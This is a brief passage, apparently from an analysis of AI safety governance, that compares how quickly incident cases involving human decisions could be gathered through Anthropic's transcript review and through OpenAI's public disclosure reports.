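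The useful incidents are those in which a person had a choice, such as whether to apply a precaution, act on an alert or resume a test. Anthropic's system for reviewing transcripts sends about 50 cases a week to a human reviewer. If every case qualified, the company could collect 639 in about 13 weeks. Public disclosures are much too slow. OpenAI published six reports with its framework and described them as covering the previous six months. At that rate, outsiders would need about 53 years to collect 639.
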